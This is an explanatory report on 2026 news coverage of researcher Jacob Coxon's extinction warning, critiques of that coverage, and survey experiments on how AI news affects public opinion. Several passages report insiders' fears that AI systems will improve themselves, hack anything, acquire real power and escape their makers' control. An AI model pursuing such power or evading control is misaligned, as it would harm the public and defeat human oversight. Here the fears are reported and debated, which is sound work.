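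Human-like words can also make a product sound harmless. *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (PetaPixel, 2026) reports that in August someone asked AP to ban the term, calling it "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". Calling a made-up legal citation a hallucination makes it sound more forgivable than calling it an error. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, worries that attributing intentions and emotions to machines exaggerates the threat, and both complaints could be right because they are about different words.

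### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned that day. The 27-year-old Briton had worked on pretraining, the early stage of building a model, when developers train it on huge amounts of text and other data. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduced most of his posts. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and thought the companies could still agree to slow down.

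The *Wall Street Journal* published an article based on an interview with him the same day, according to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026), and CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him that evening. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, then publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

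Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) told readers that the warnings it reported were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". The editors explained that they published them because they thought members of Congress and federal officials needed to know what AI's creators were saying. This explanation was unusually candid and gave readers a way to judge the decision to publish. The editors also clarified that nobody was describing an imminent danger. The researchers were concerned that AI would soon be able to improve itself and so become much harder to predict or control.

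On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call. When Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and saw some chance of things going wrong, but not such a high one. That account comes from *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Fox News media column.

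Some journalists misattributed the 10% estimate, which came from Hubinger, who had not left his job. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, a column for The Irish Times, attributed it to Coxon and wrote that Amodei had publicly agreed with it. David Muir of ABC attributed it to "a former AI researcher". The error matters because a current head of alignment research is a more surprising source for such a number than someone who has just quit.

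By Monday, 14 September, the story led the American networks. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* that day with the words "Doomsday warning!", according to *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column carried by the Maryland radio station WFMD.

Politicians responded quickly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, though many accounts of the reaction include him. Donald Trump, when asked whether AI worried him, said his concern was losing to China. He later called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Journal* profile of Coxon in Hindustan Times. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admired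 Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible.

### Why this warning spread when earlier ones had not

Other people, several of them far better known, had said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views on X within days. By comparison, Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in its first 48 hours.

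These figures count views, and one person can account for several. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, nevertheless described the posts as "seen by 100 million people". The number of people was certainly smaller, perhaps much smaller, but the comparison with Leike and Sharma holds if views per person were similar for all three posts.

Other evidence suggests the story reached people beyond its usual audience. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, according to a *Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Two parents approached a congressman about AI at his daughter's hockey game, and a Miami pastor got questions about it at Bible study. Nate Soares, the MIRI president, sold more copies of his book on extinction on the Wednesday than in a normal week.

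One plausible cause is that colleagues endorsed the warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but that is much harder when a senior researcher who is staying agrees. Not all the endorsements were as independent. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had been on Britain's mathematics olympiad team with him. Lichtenberg lists Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but the *Journal*'s profile reports that he had left for METR in late August.

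Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready to listen. Polls show that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of that year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it. Leike and Hinton had no such backlash to draw on. People who already disliked AI because of their electricity bills may have been quicker to share a post about its other dangers.

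The Hugging Face breach must also have helped, because it gave reporters an event to set beside a prediction. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a letter signed after the breach, in July, caused no comparable panic. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and were much more senior than Coxon.

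Wording may explain part of the difference. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about management. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all and gave a date. Coxon also had a major newspaper and a television interview lined up for the first day, so reporters who noticed his post that evening already had a story to follow.

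Who helped to spread it is disputed. The *Journal* found that AI safety nonprofits quickly amplified his statements, and that some of their funders had connections to effective altruism. Allies of the Trump administration suspected a coordinated campaign. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but made his own decision, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. ASCII.jp reported no independent evidence that political groups or funders had organised it. Both sides may be partly right, since supporters could have coordinated the early promotion but not the interest of millions of strangers.

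Chance could have played a larger part than any of this. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which hearing a claim more often makes it seem more plausible, so people repeat it and others hear it more often. Something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first can set off a cascade. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more or less credible than Hinton. With only about five comparable warnings, nobody can work out how much each cause contributed.

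### Publicity for the industry

Karl Bode, an independent journalist, made the fiercest case that reporters had served the industry's interests. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) argues that talk of doomsday helps technology companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and distances executives from their own bad decisions. Meanwhile, he says, the press neglects the weakening of American regulators, cuts to the government's cybersecurity staff, and companies that have abandoned their climate goals. He argues that media owners also benefit, because stories about rogue software attract clicks without offending anyone powerful.

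This requires only that the coverage suited the companies, not that they planned anything or that Coxon was insincere. Bode is also right that Coxon's posts contained little evidence and that outlets such as *The New York Times* still treated him as a brave rebel.

His argument is weaker where he describes the claim itself. He writes that the press falsely told the public that software had become sentient and was considering killing everyone. Coxon doesn't mention sentience in the posts, but claims that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the companies can't be relied on to control them. This may be wrong, but showing that software isn't sentient doesn't refute it.

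The AI industry did not obviously enjoy the attention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI companies as "in full panic", afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. That is good evidence about his motives but little evidence about whether Anthropic, then weeks away from a share offering, benefited from the attention.

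Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related criticism more carefully. It finds "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from, and attributes this to journalists' assumption that the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender complains that such coverage treats industry insiders as the experts, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and everyone else only as sceptics.

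The German study of who gets quoted suggests that this problem predates the coverage of Coxon, since people who build the technology were already the largest group of experts. Experience training models is relevant to judging how fast they are improving, but much less relevant to judging whether governments, armies or hospitals would let software take control of anything important. Few of the September interviewers seem to have asked a political scientist or a security official about that.

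### Alarmism and taking sides

Conservative critics attacked much of the same coverage for frightening people. The Fox column accuses broadcasters of offering "Forecasts, not facts". Bonilla (2026) suspects a campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published by NewsBusters, a site that looks for liberal bias. He praises CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. All three networks had the same top story that night, so CBS showed that calmer coverage was possible.

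The charge of alarmism fits some of the coverage better than the rest. One breakfast programme opened with the words "Doomsday warning!", which is hard to defend. But ABC's David Muir, whom the Fox column accuses of sounding like a disaster movie, began his broadcast with the president "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", which an alarmist would be unlikely to do.

The media column in Formosa Deportiva argues, more convincingly, that the volume of coverage fed a sense of imminent crisis. Even careful articles can have that effect when there are enough of them. The writer doesn't claim that most journalists had joined the pessimists. He says reporters have little idea how serious the threat is, and can hardly be expected to know when the industry itself can't agree.

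Bernice Harvey, a retired technology entrepreneur, made the accusation of advocacy in an essay for Blaze Media (2026). The essay appeared no later than 8 September, so it isn't about Coxon. She accuses *The New York Times* of siding with rationalists and effective altruists while presenting itself as neutral. She says the paper supports export controls on chips, portrays Amodei as a champion of safety, and ignores consumer protection, monopoly and the Constitution. She is right that "safety" can imply a set of policies. A newspaper that quotes only people who favour export controls has taken a position on those controls, even if every quotation is accurate.

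Harvey doesn't name a specific article, so readers can't check her description of the *Times* against an example. Her list of neglected subjects resembles Bode's, although he writes from the left and she from the right. Both want more coverage of monopoly, workers and the interests behind the warnings.

Critics on the right also disputed Coxon's standing. The Daily Wire complained that the *Journal*'s exclusive didn't mention how new he was at Anthropic until the tenth paragraph. He had been there for about four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of the editing, though other outlets made worse mistakes. In its headline on the AP story, Fortune described him as alarmed by what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he spent those years at two companies. The Daily Wire also concluded that he must have joined Anthropic intending to quit, but his short stay is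 thin evidence of that.

Fox also had a stake in the argument. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on the network, while its commentators spent much of the following week defending the AI industry, according to *Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a critic's digest of 20 hours of the network's programmes. The choice of clips could easily reflect the critic's own opinions, but the Fox column on network bias is hardly neutral either.

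### Readers left without answers, and an alarm that came late

Some critics objected less to the tone of the coverage than to how little it helped readers decide what to think. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in The Irish Times, Linehan (2026) wrote that it "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Fortune (2026) complained in a headline that Coxon himself had failed to answer the most essential question, what to do about the danger. He had mentioned agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, but only in a few lines near the end of a long series of posts.

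This seems the most useful of the criticisms, because a newspaper could act on it whatever its editors believed about extinction. It could explain, for example, who would have to agree to a slowdown and who would check that they kept to it. But an honest article may have to end without an answer when the experts have none, and Hubinger himself had said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

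Others thought the press should have warned people years earlier. Soares had been warning about extinction for years, and told the *Journal* that the message "never broke containment until now". The filmmaker Daniel Roher had released a documentary on AI's dangers in March 2026, but it got mixed reviews and had less impact than he had expected. An ex-girlfriend messaged Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, to say that this was what he had been saying all along.

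Defenders of the September coverage can argue that it was a correction. If well-informed people had believed since at least 2023 that AI might kill everyone, that was already news then, and the sudden flood of stories shows only that editors were late to cover it. Axios' editors made a similar argument about the present. After months of talking to dozens of people inside AI companies, who sounded increasingly frightened, they thought it "reckless not to take them seriously".

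This is a persuasive case for reporting that insiders are afraid, but it doesn't show that their fears are justified, which is Soares's main concern. The people who thought the alarm was overdue also gained from it. Soares sold books, and Palisade received several unusual individual donations that week, including one of $40,000. Anyone who discounts the companies' warnings because of a share price should also discount those from Soares and Palisade a little.

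### October and November

By October, much of the writing was about the coverage itself. In *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, a media roundup dated 19 October, White (2026) reported that AP had updated its standards. The roundup also listed an *Atlantic* article that called newsrooms' acceptance of OpenAI's money a risky bargain, and a report that CNN had signed an AI deal with Google. CNN had interviewed both Coxon and Amodei a month earlier, so people could now ask the same questions about its coverage as about that of publishers with older deals.

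Navaroli's column followed on 22 October. Four days later, The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) placed the warnings in a long line of failed prophecies, calling the end of the world "one of humanity's oldest catch cries". That history is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It's a weaker reason to ignore a particular danger, because anyone alive to look back on past prophecies of the end of the world will find that they all failed, whether or not the next one is true.

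In late November, *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were sitting on a "bombshell" that could disrupt a cornerstone of security for banks and governments within months, as TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* recounts. The fear is that AI may soon break the encryption that protects most digital information, which experts had expected only a working quantum computer to do. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", and the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, described recent AI developments as a significant threat to information security.

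The companies were again warning the public about their own technology, but this time journalists could also report a remedy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet and others signed an open letter urging organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A bank can make that switch whether or not it believes AI will cause extinction. TechCentral.ie's columnist has seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI will wipe out life on earth, but he took the encryption warning seriously enough to explain it to his readers.

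## What experiments show about news stories and opinions of AI

Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience in September 2026 and probably left some readers more worried about AI. The number of views can't show how many, because people who already feared AI were presumably the most likely to read and share the post. Researchers avoid this problem with survey experiments, in which they choose at random who reads which text and then ask everyone the same questions.

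### Why researchers assign stories at random

Asking people's opinions before and after they hear something is not enough to show its effect. In March 2026, 89 people filled in the same questionnaire before and after a talk at Harvard University about AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Newcomers to the subject moved most, with 60% raising their estimates and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

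The researchers had no group that answered twice without hearing the talk, so they could not tell how much of the rise was due to it. The talk is the obvious explanation, but some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted the second time, and others may have thought harder about the question on seeing it again.

Random assignment supplies the comparison. If researchers draw lots among several thousand people, each group gets about the same mix of worriers, enthusiasts and people who have never given AI a thought. Whatever else is in the news that day affects all the groups equally. The effect of a story is then the difference between the average answers:

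$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{story}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Chance can still make the groups differ a little. With $n$ people in each group and answers whose standard deviation (a measure of their spread) is $\sigma$, 95% of estimates fall within about $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ of the true effect. That margin is 0.09 standard deviations with 1,000 people per group and 0.28 with 100. One story usually has a small effect, so with 100 people per group, researchers often can't distinguish it from no effect.

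### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive and that people should discuss actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and replies to it. Many critics of extinction coverage share the view that fear of a distant catastrophe takes away concern that should go to biased software or deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

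The researchers ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so the total was 10,800 people.

The researchers took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in content. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines.

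In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The researchers then realised that this question may mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with seeing no headlines.

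| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
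| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The last column corrects it for the number of tests. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if none were true.

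Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the table's seven estimates for present harms rose, though only one rise remained significant after the correction. The seventh, for the impact of present harms, fell by 0.42, which just misses significance after the correction.

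That drop of 0.42 is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment did not reproduce it. Calculating from its p-value of 0.45, I find that the third experiment's result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40, so the earlier drop lies well outside that range. Half of the earlier sample was British, and its participants rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. But a distraction effect that appears only under those conditions would be a weak reason to tell editors to drop a subject.

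Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took extinction literally. The scale stopped at 10, so anyone who rated the impact of misinformation a 9 could rate extinction only one point higher.

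The study is much less informative about how people read news at home. Paid participants read what is on the screen, while newspaper readers can skip stories. People don't normally see five extinction headlines in a row, and few read a headline expecting questions about it. Participants also saw only headlines and opening lines, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to a long article that includes an expert's objections further down.

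### Concern is cheap, attention is not

A rating scale also lets people worry about one danger without worrying less about another, since they can give every danger a 9. The critics are mostly worried about front pages, research grants and legislators' time, which are limited. Their complaint concerns agenda-setting, whereas the ratings mainly measure what people think once a researcher has raised the subject. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in their first two experiments, but they based their main test on the ratings.

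The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Some readers of the study have gone beyond that limit. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

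The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps, one of which is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, there would still need to be evidence that the money drew effort away from present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from those harms.

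A researcher could test the critics' claim by counting newspaper articles on deepfakes, biased software and privacy in the weeks after Coxon resigned, then comparing the count with the same outlets' usual output. A fall would support the critics even if readers' opinions had not changed.

### Frightening texts and human-like words

Reporters also disagree about whether phrases like "went rogue" mislead readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested milder wording of this kind between January and May 2026. They took excerpts from published articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products) and edited each into two versions with the same content. For example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the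 mechanisms behind them" in the other.

Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. The analysis covered 815 Americans. For the results the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the text has an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{it has none})}$$

A Bayes factor well above 1 supports an effect, one well below 1 supports no effect, and one near 1 is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish the last two cases, so Bayes factors are useful when there may be no difference.

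For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured no difference between the human-like and the neutral wording, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The outcomes included how people divided responsibility for harm between the user, the developer and the AI itself, for example when a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. These results count against the argument that human-like language leads people to blame companies less. However, the texts were calm explanations of how software works, so wording such as "rogue AI hacks company" might still have an effect. Hou and colleagues also note that a small effect could matter if millions of people see such language every day.

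Another 97 participants read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risk, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society much less favourably (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given the subject of the excerpts.

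The change in society's overall view of AI is the better supported of the two, because the question was the same both times. The questions about safety testing differed before and after, in a fixed order, so the questions themselves could explain part of that change. Like the Harvard survey, the doomsday analysis is weakened by comparing people only with themselves and not with another group.

Presenting the same numbers differently can affect opinions of AI. In an experiment by Kim and Song, people trusted an AI more when they read that it succeeded 80% of the time than when they read that it failed 20% of the time. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites that result and adds seven experiments on job losses. Some participants read that AI would replace 77% of jobs, including service, manufacturing and agriculture. Others read the same sentence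 with figures added: service (24%), manufacturing (26%) and agriculture (27%).

People who saw the breakdown felt less threatened by AI in all seven experiments. The researchers' explanation is that people add up the items in a plain list as evidence but tend to average a list of percentages. The three percentages add up to 77 but average about 26. In one experiment the breakdown was less threatening even when the total was larger. A careful reporter who includes the breakdown may therefore reassure readers without meaning to. The effect appeared mainly among people comfortable with ambiguous information.

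### AI as a helper and AI as a replacement

The closest test of enhancement framing against replacement framing was an experiment with managers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervise staff to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI makes workers more productive, and another summarised research on how it may displace them. The third gave neutral facts about AI companies, to control for the effect of simply watching something about AI.

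The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, and the researchers can rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations on any outcome. The video about job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of those who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if it had no effect. The video also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not planning to replace staff with AI.

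Merritt and colleagues think the productivity video failed because the managers already believed its message. Before watching, over 70% of them felt positive about AI, and more than half expected it to support workers, while 13% expected it to displace them. The video did make managers more eager to promote AI if their teams made little use of it or their executives gave it little support. A company selling an AI assistant may gain little from telling customers who already like the product another story about saved hours, and a story about a firm that replaced 700 agents could put them off.

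The two videos presented different facts, though, so this was emphasis framing. It doesn't show what would happen if two articles described the same product, one as a colleague and the other as a substitute. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, an experiment registered by researchers at the University of Cagliari, comes closer to testing this. Workers are randomly assigned to see AI presented as replacing labour, complementing it or requiring new skills, and then answer questions about welfare policies. The registry entry gives the design but no results.

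None of these experiments used real news coverage of a company's AI product. Merritt and colleagues wrote their own scripts, and Hoes and Gilardi rewrote their headlines. Hou and colleagues drew on published material that included press releases, but chose neutral explanations. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants read positive or negative newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people. They rated the positive articles more favourably, especially in how the articles made them feel. These ratings show that readers notice a slant, which is necessary but not sufficient for the slant to persuade them.

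*Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a conference abstract by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, describes the experiments whose design is closest to real business news. Participants in Britain and the United States choose whether to read stories about firms known in their region. The researchers expect layoffs to attract readers and make them feel worse about AI, whether the firm is growing or shrinking. The abstract reports no results.

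### News about jobs, and what readers want done

Warnings about jobs seem to change opinions only modestly. In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. A control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the three dates together raised worry about unemployment modestly. They barely changed support for retraining or a universal basic income, or views of when the job losses would come.

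Of the three date groups, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable. That may be right, but the result doesn't establish that the 2060 date worried people more than the 2026 date did. Testing that requires comparing the date groups with each other, and according to the summary, people given near dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones.

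A larger experiment found clearer effects on policy views. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

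| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

The experiment also measured behaviour by letting participants sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered stated willingness to sign by about three points, even though the balanced statement made people more likely to want action from politicians.

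The statements also moved people towards the middle: the pessimistic one had more effect on those who began with positive beliefs about the technology, and the optimistic one on those who began with negative beliefs. However, this politician had no party, while political statements usually come from a party that listeners like or dislike.

Other experiments give mixed results on regulation and fear for one's job:

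- Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about technology's effects on routine or white-collar work. Attitudes to regulation moved only modestly on average, but strongly among people who knew more about technology.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.
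- In the United States and Germany, scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced worries about it, according to Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*. The response depended on what people already believed.
- Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation. This changed how much tax and government support they wanted, but not all of their plans at work.

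Using AI can have a different effect from reading about it. In an experiment with 1,041 people, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had working-age British adults try generative AI. Participants who tried it felt no more at risk of losing their jobs and liked the technology better, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, seemingly because they were thinking of other people's jobs.

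Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue from a test with 1,063 people that near-term harms such as lost jobs and damaged mental health engage the public more than extinction does. Three of them work for a foundation or a think tank, and another for a campaign agency, so they know the problem well but also want a message they can use. Ten months later, Coxon's extinction warning spread further than any warning about jobs had. That is one case, and a post can attract a lot of attention without producing the sustained campaign the researchers had in mind.

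### When people choose their own news

Surveys that link news habits to opinions cover what people really read, which experiments don't. But the link may exist because people's opinions affect what they read, rather than the reverse. Suppose 100 people worry about AI and 100 don't, and no article has ever changed anyone's mind. If 60 of the worried people and 30 of the others follow AI news, then 67% of the followers are worried (60 of 90), compared with 36% of everyone else (40 of 110). Someone could wrongly conclude from these figures that AI news makes people anxious.

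*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were more interested in AI and searched more actively for information about it were also more aware of the European Union's AI rules. The study describes interest and searching as shaping awareness, but hearing about the rules might also lead someone to look for more information. A job in technology could lead to all three.

The way a study measures exposure to AI can also hide effects. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which examines support for slowing or banning some kinds of AI among 1,099 American adults in 2023, accounts for exposure by averaging how often people used AI systems and how often they came across news or stories about AI. If trying AI makes people like it more, as in the British experiment, and alarming news makes them like it less, the average could show no effect even if both effects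 exist.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and scientists in general. Media habits and political ideology predicted views of AI much less well than views of the other two. News may have had little influence on opinions of AI, or conservative and liberal outlets may have run similarly worrying coverage. AI may also have been too new for people to have chosen news that matched their opinion of it, as many have on climate. The coverage of 2026 may have begun to change that.

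A survey that was under way on 8 September 2026 would be more useful than any of these. People who answered on the 7th and on the 10th would differ mainly in whether they could have heard of Coxon, provided the survey company contacted similar kinds of people on both days.

### From one sitting to a year of headlines

Most of these experiments ask their questions minutes after the story, which leaves out how long an effect lasts. This matters a great deal for what repeated coverage does. If each story shifts opinion by $e$ and a share $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next story, the total settles at

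$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

The quarter-point rise from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines is compatible with regular coverage having either little effect on opinion or a very large one, depending on how much of the rise lasts until the next story. If a fifth lasts, a steady stream of such stories adds up to about 0.3 of a point, hardly more than one story alone. If nine-tenths lasts, the total is 2.5 points, over half the length of a five-point scale, though readers would surely stop responding before then.

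The people in the experiments also differ from the general public. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Merritt and colleagues all recruited on Prolific, whose members are more at ease online than most people. Hou and colleagues then excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so their results describe attentive readers. This removed 38 of the 200 people who read the neutral text about language models and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. The difference may be due to chance, but excluding people after they have read the text can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

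Findings differ on who is easiest to persuade. In the Harvard study, people new to the subject changed their opinions most, and managers with little experience of AI responded most to the productivity video. But Heinrich and Witko found that people who knew technology well responded most. This may be because expert audiences have already heard general arguments about extinction or productivity, while a specific claim about white-collar jobs means more to people who can picture the software doing the work.

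In ordinary life, people also see reassuring stories alongside frightening ones. The balanced statement in the three-country experiment comes closest to reproducing this. If its hopeful and gloomy halves had counted equally, support for intervention should have risen by about two points, midway between the effects of the hopeful statement (−2.6) and the gloomy one (+6.7). It rose by four, which may mean that bad news weighs more, although a two-point difference could be due to chance.

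Participants have also seen news about AI before an experiment begins. By February 2024, the control group in the first distraction experiment had seen a year of articles about ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction, so the experiment measured only the added effect of five more headlines. Researchers who repeated it after September 2026 might well find a smaller effect, and would have to work out whether extinction stories don't persuade people or had already persuaded everyone they could.

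## What polls show about public opinion and news coverage

Experiments show how a single story affects its readers. Polls cover the whole public, but they are much better at showing what people think than why, because respondents have all lived through the same year of news. Even what people seem to think depends heavily on the question they are asked.

### Three polls on human survival

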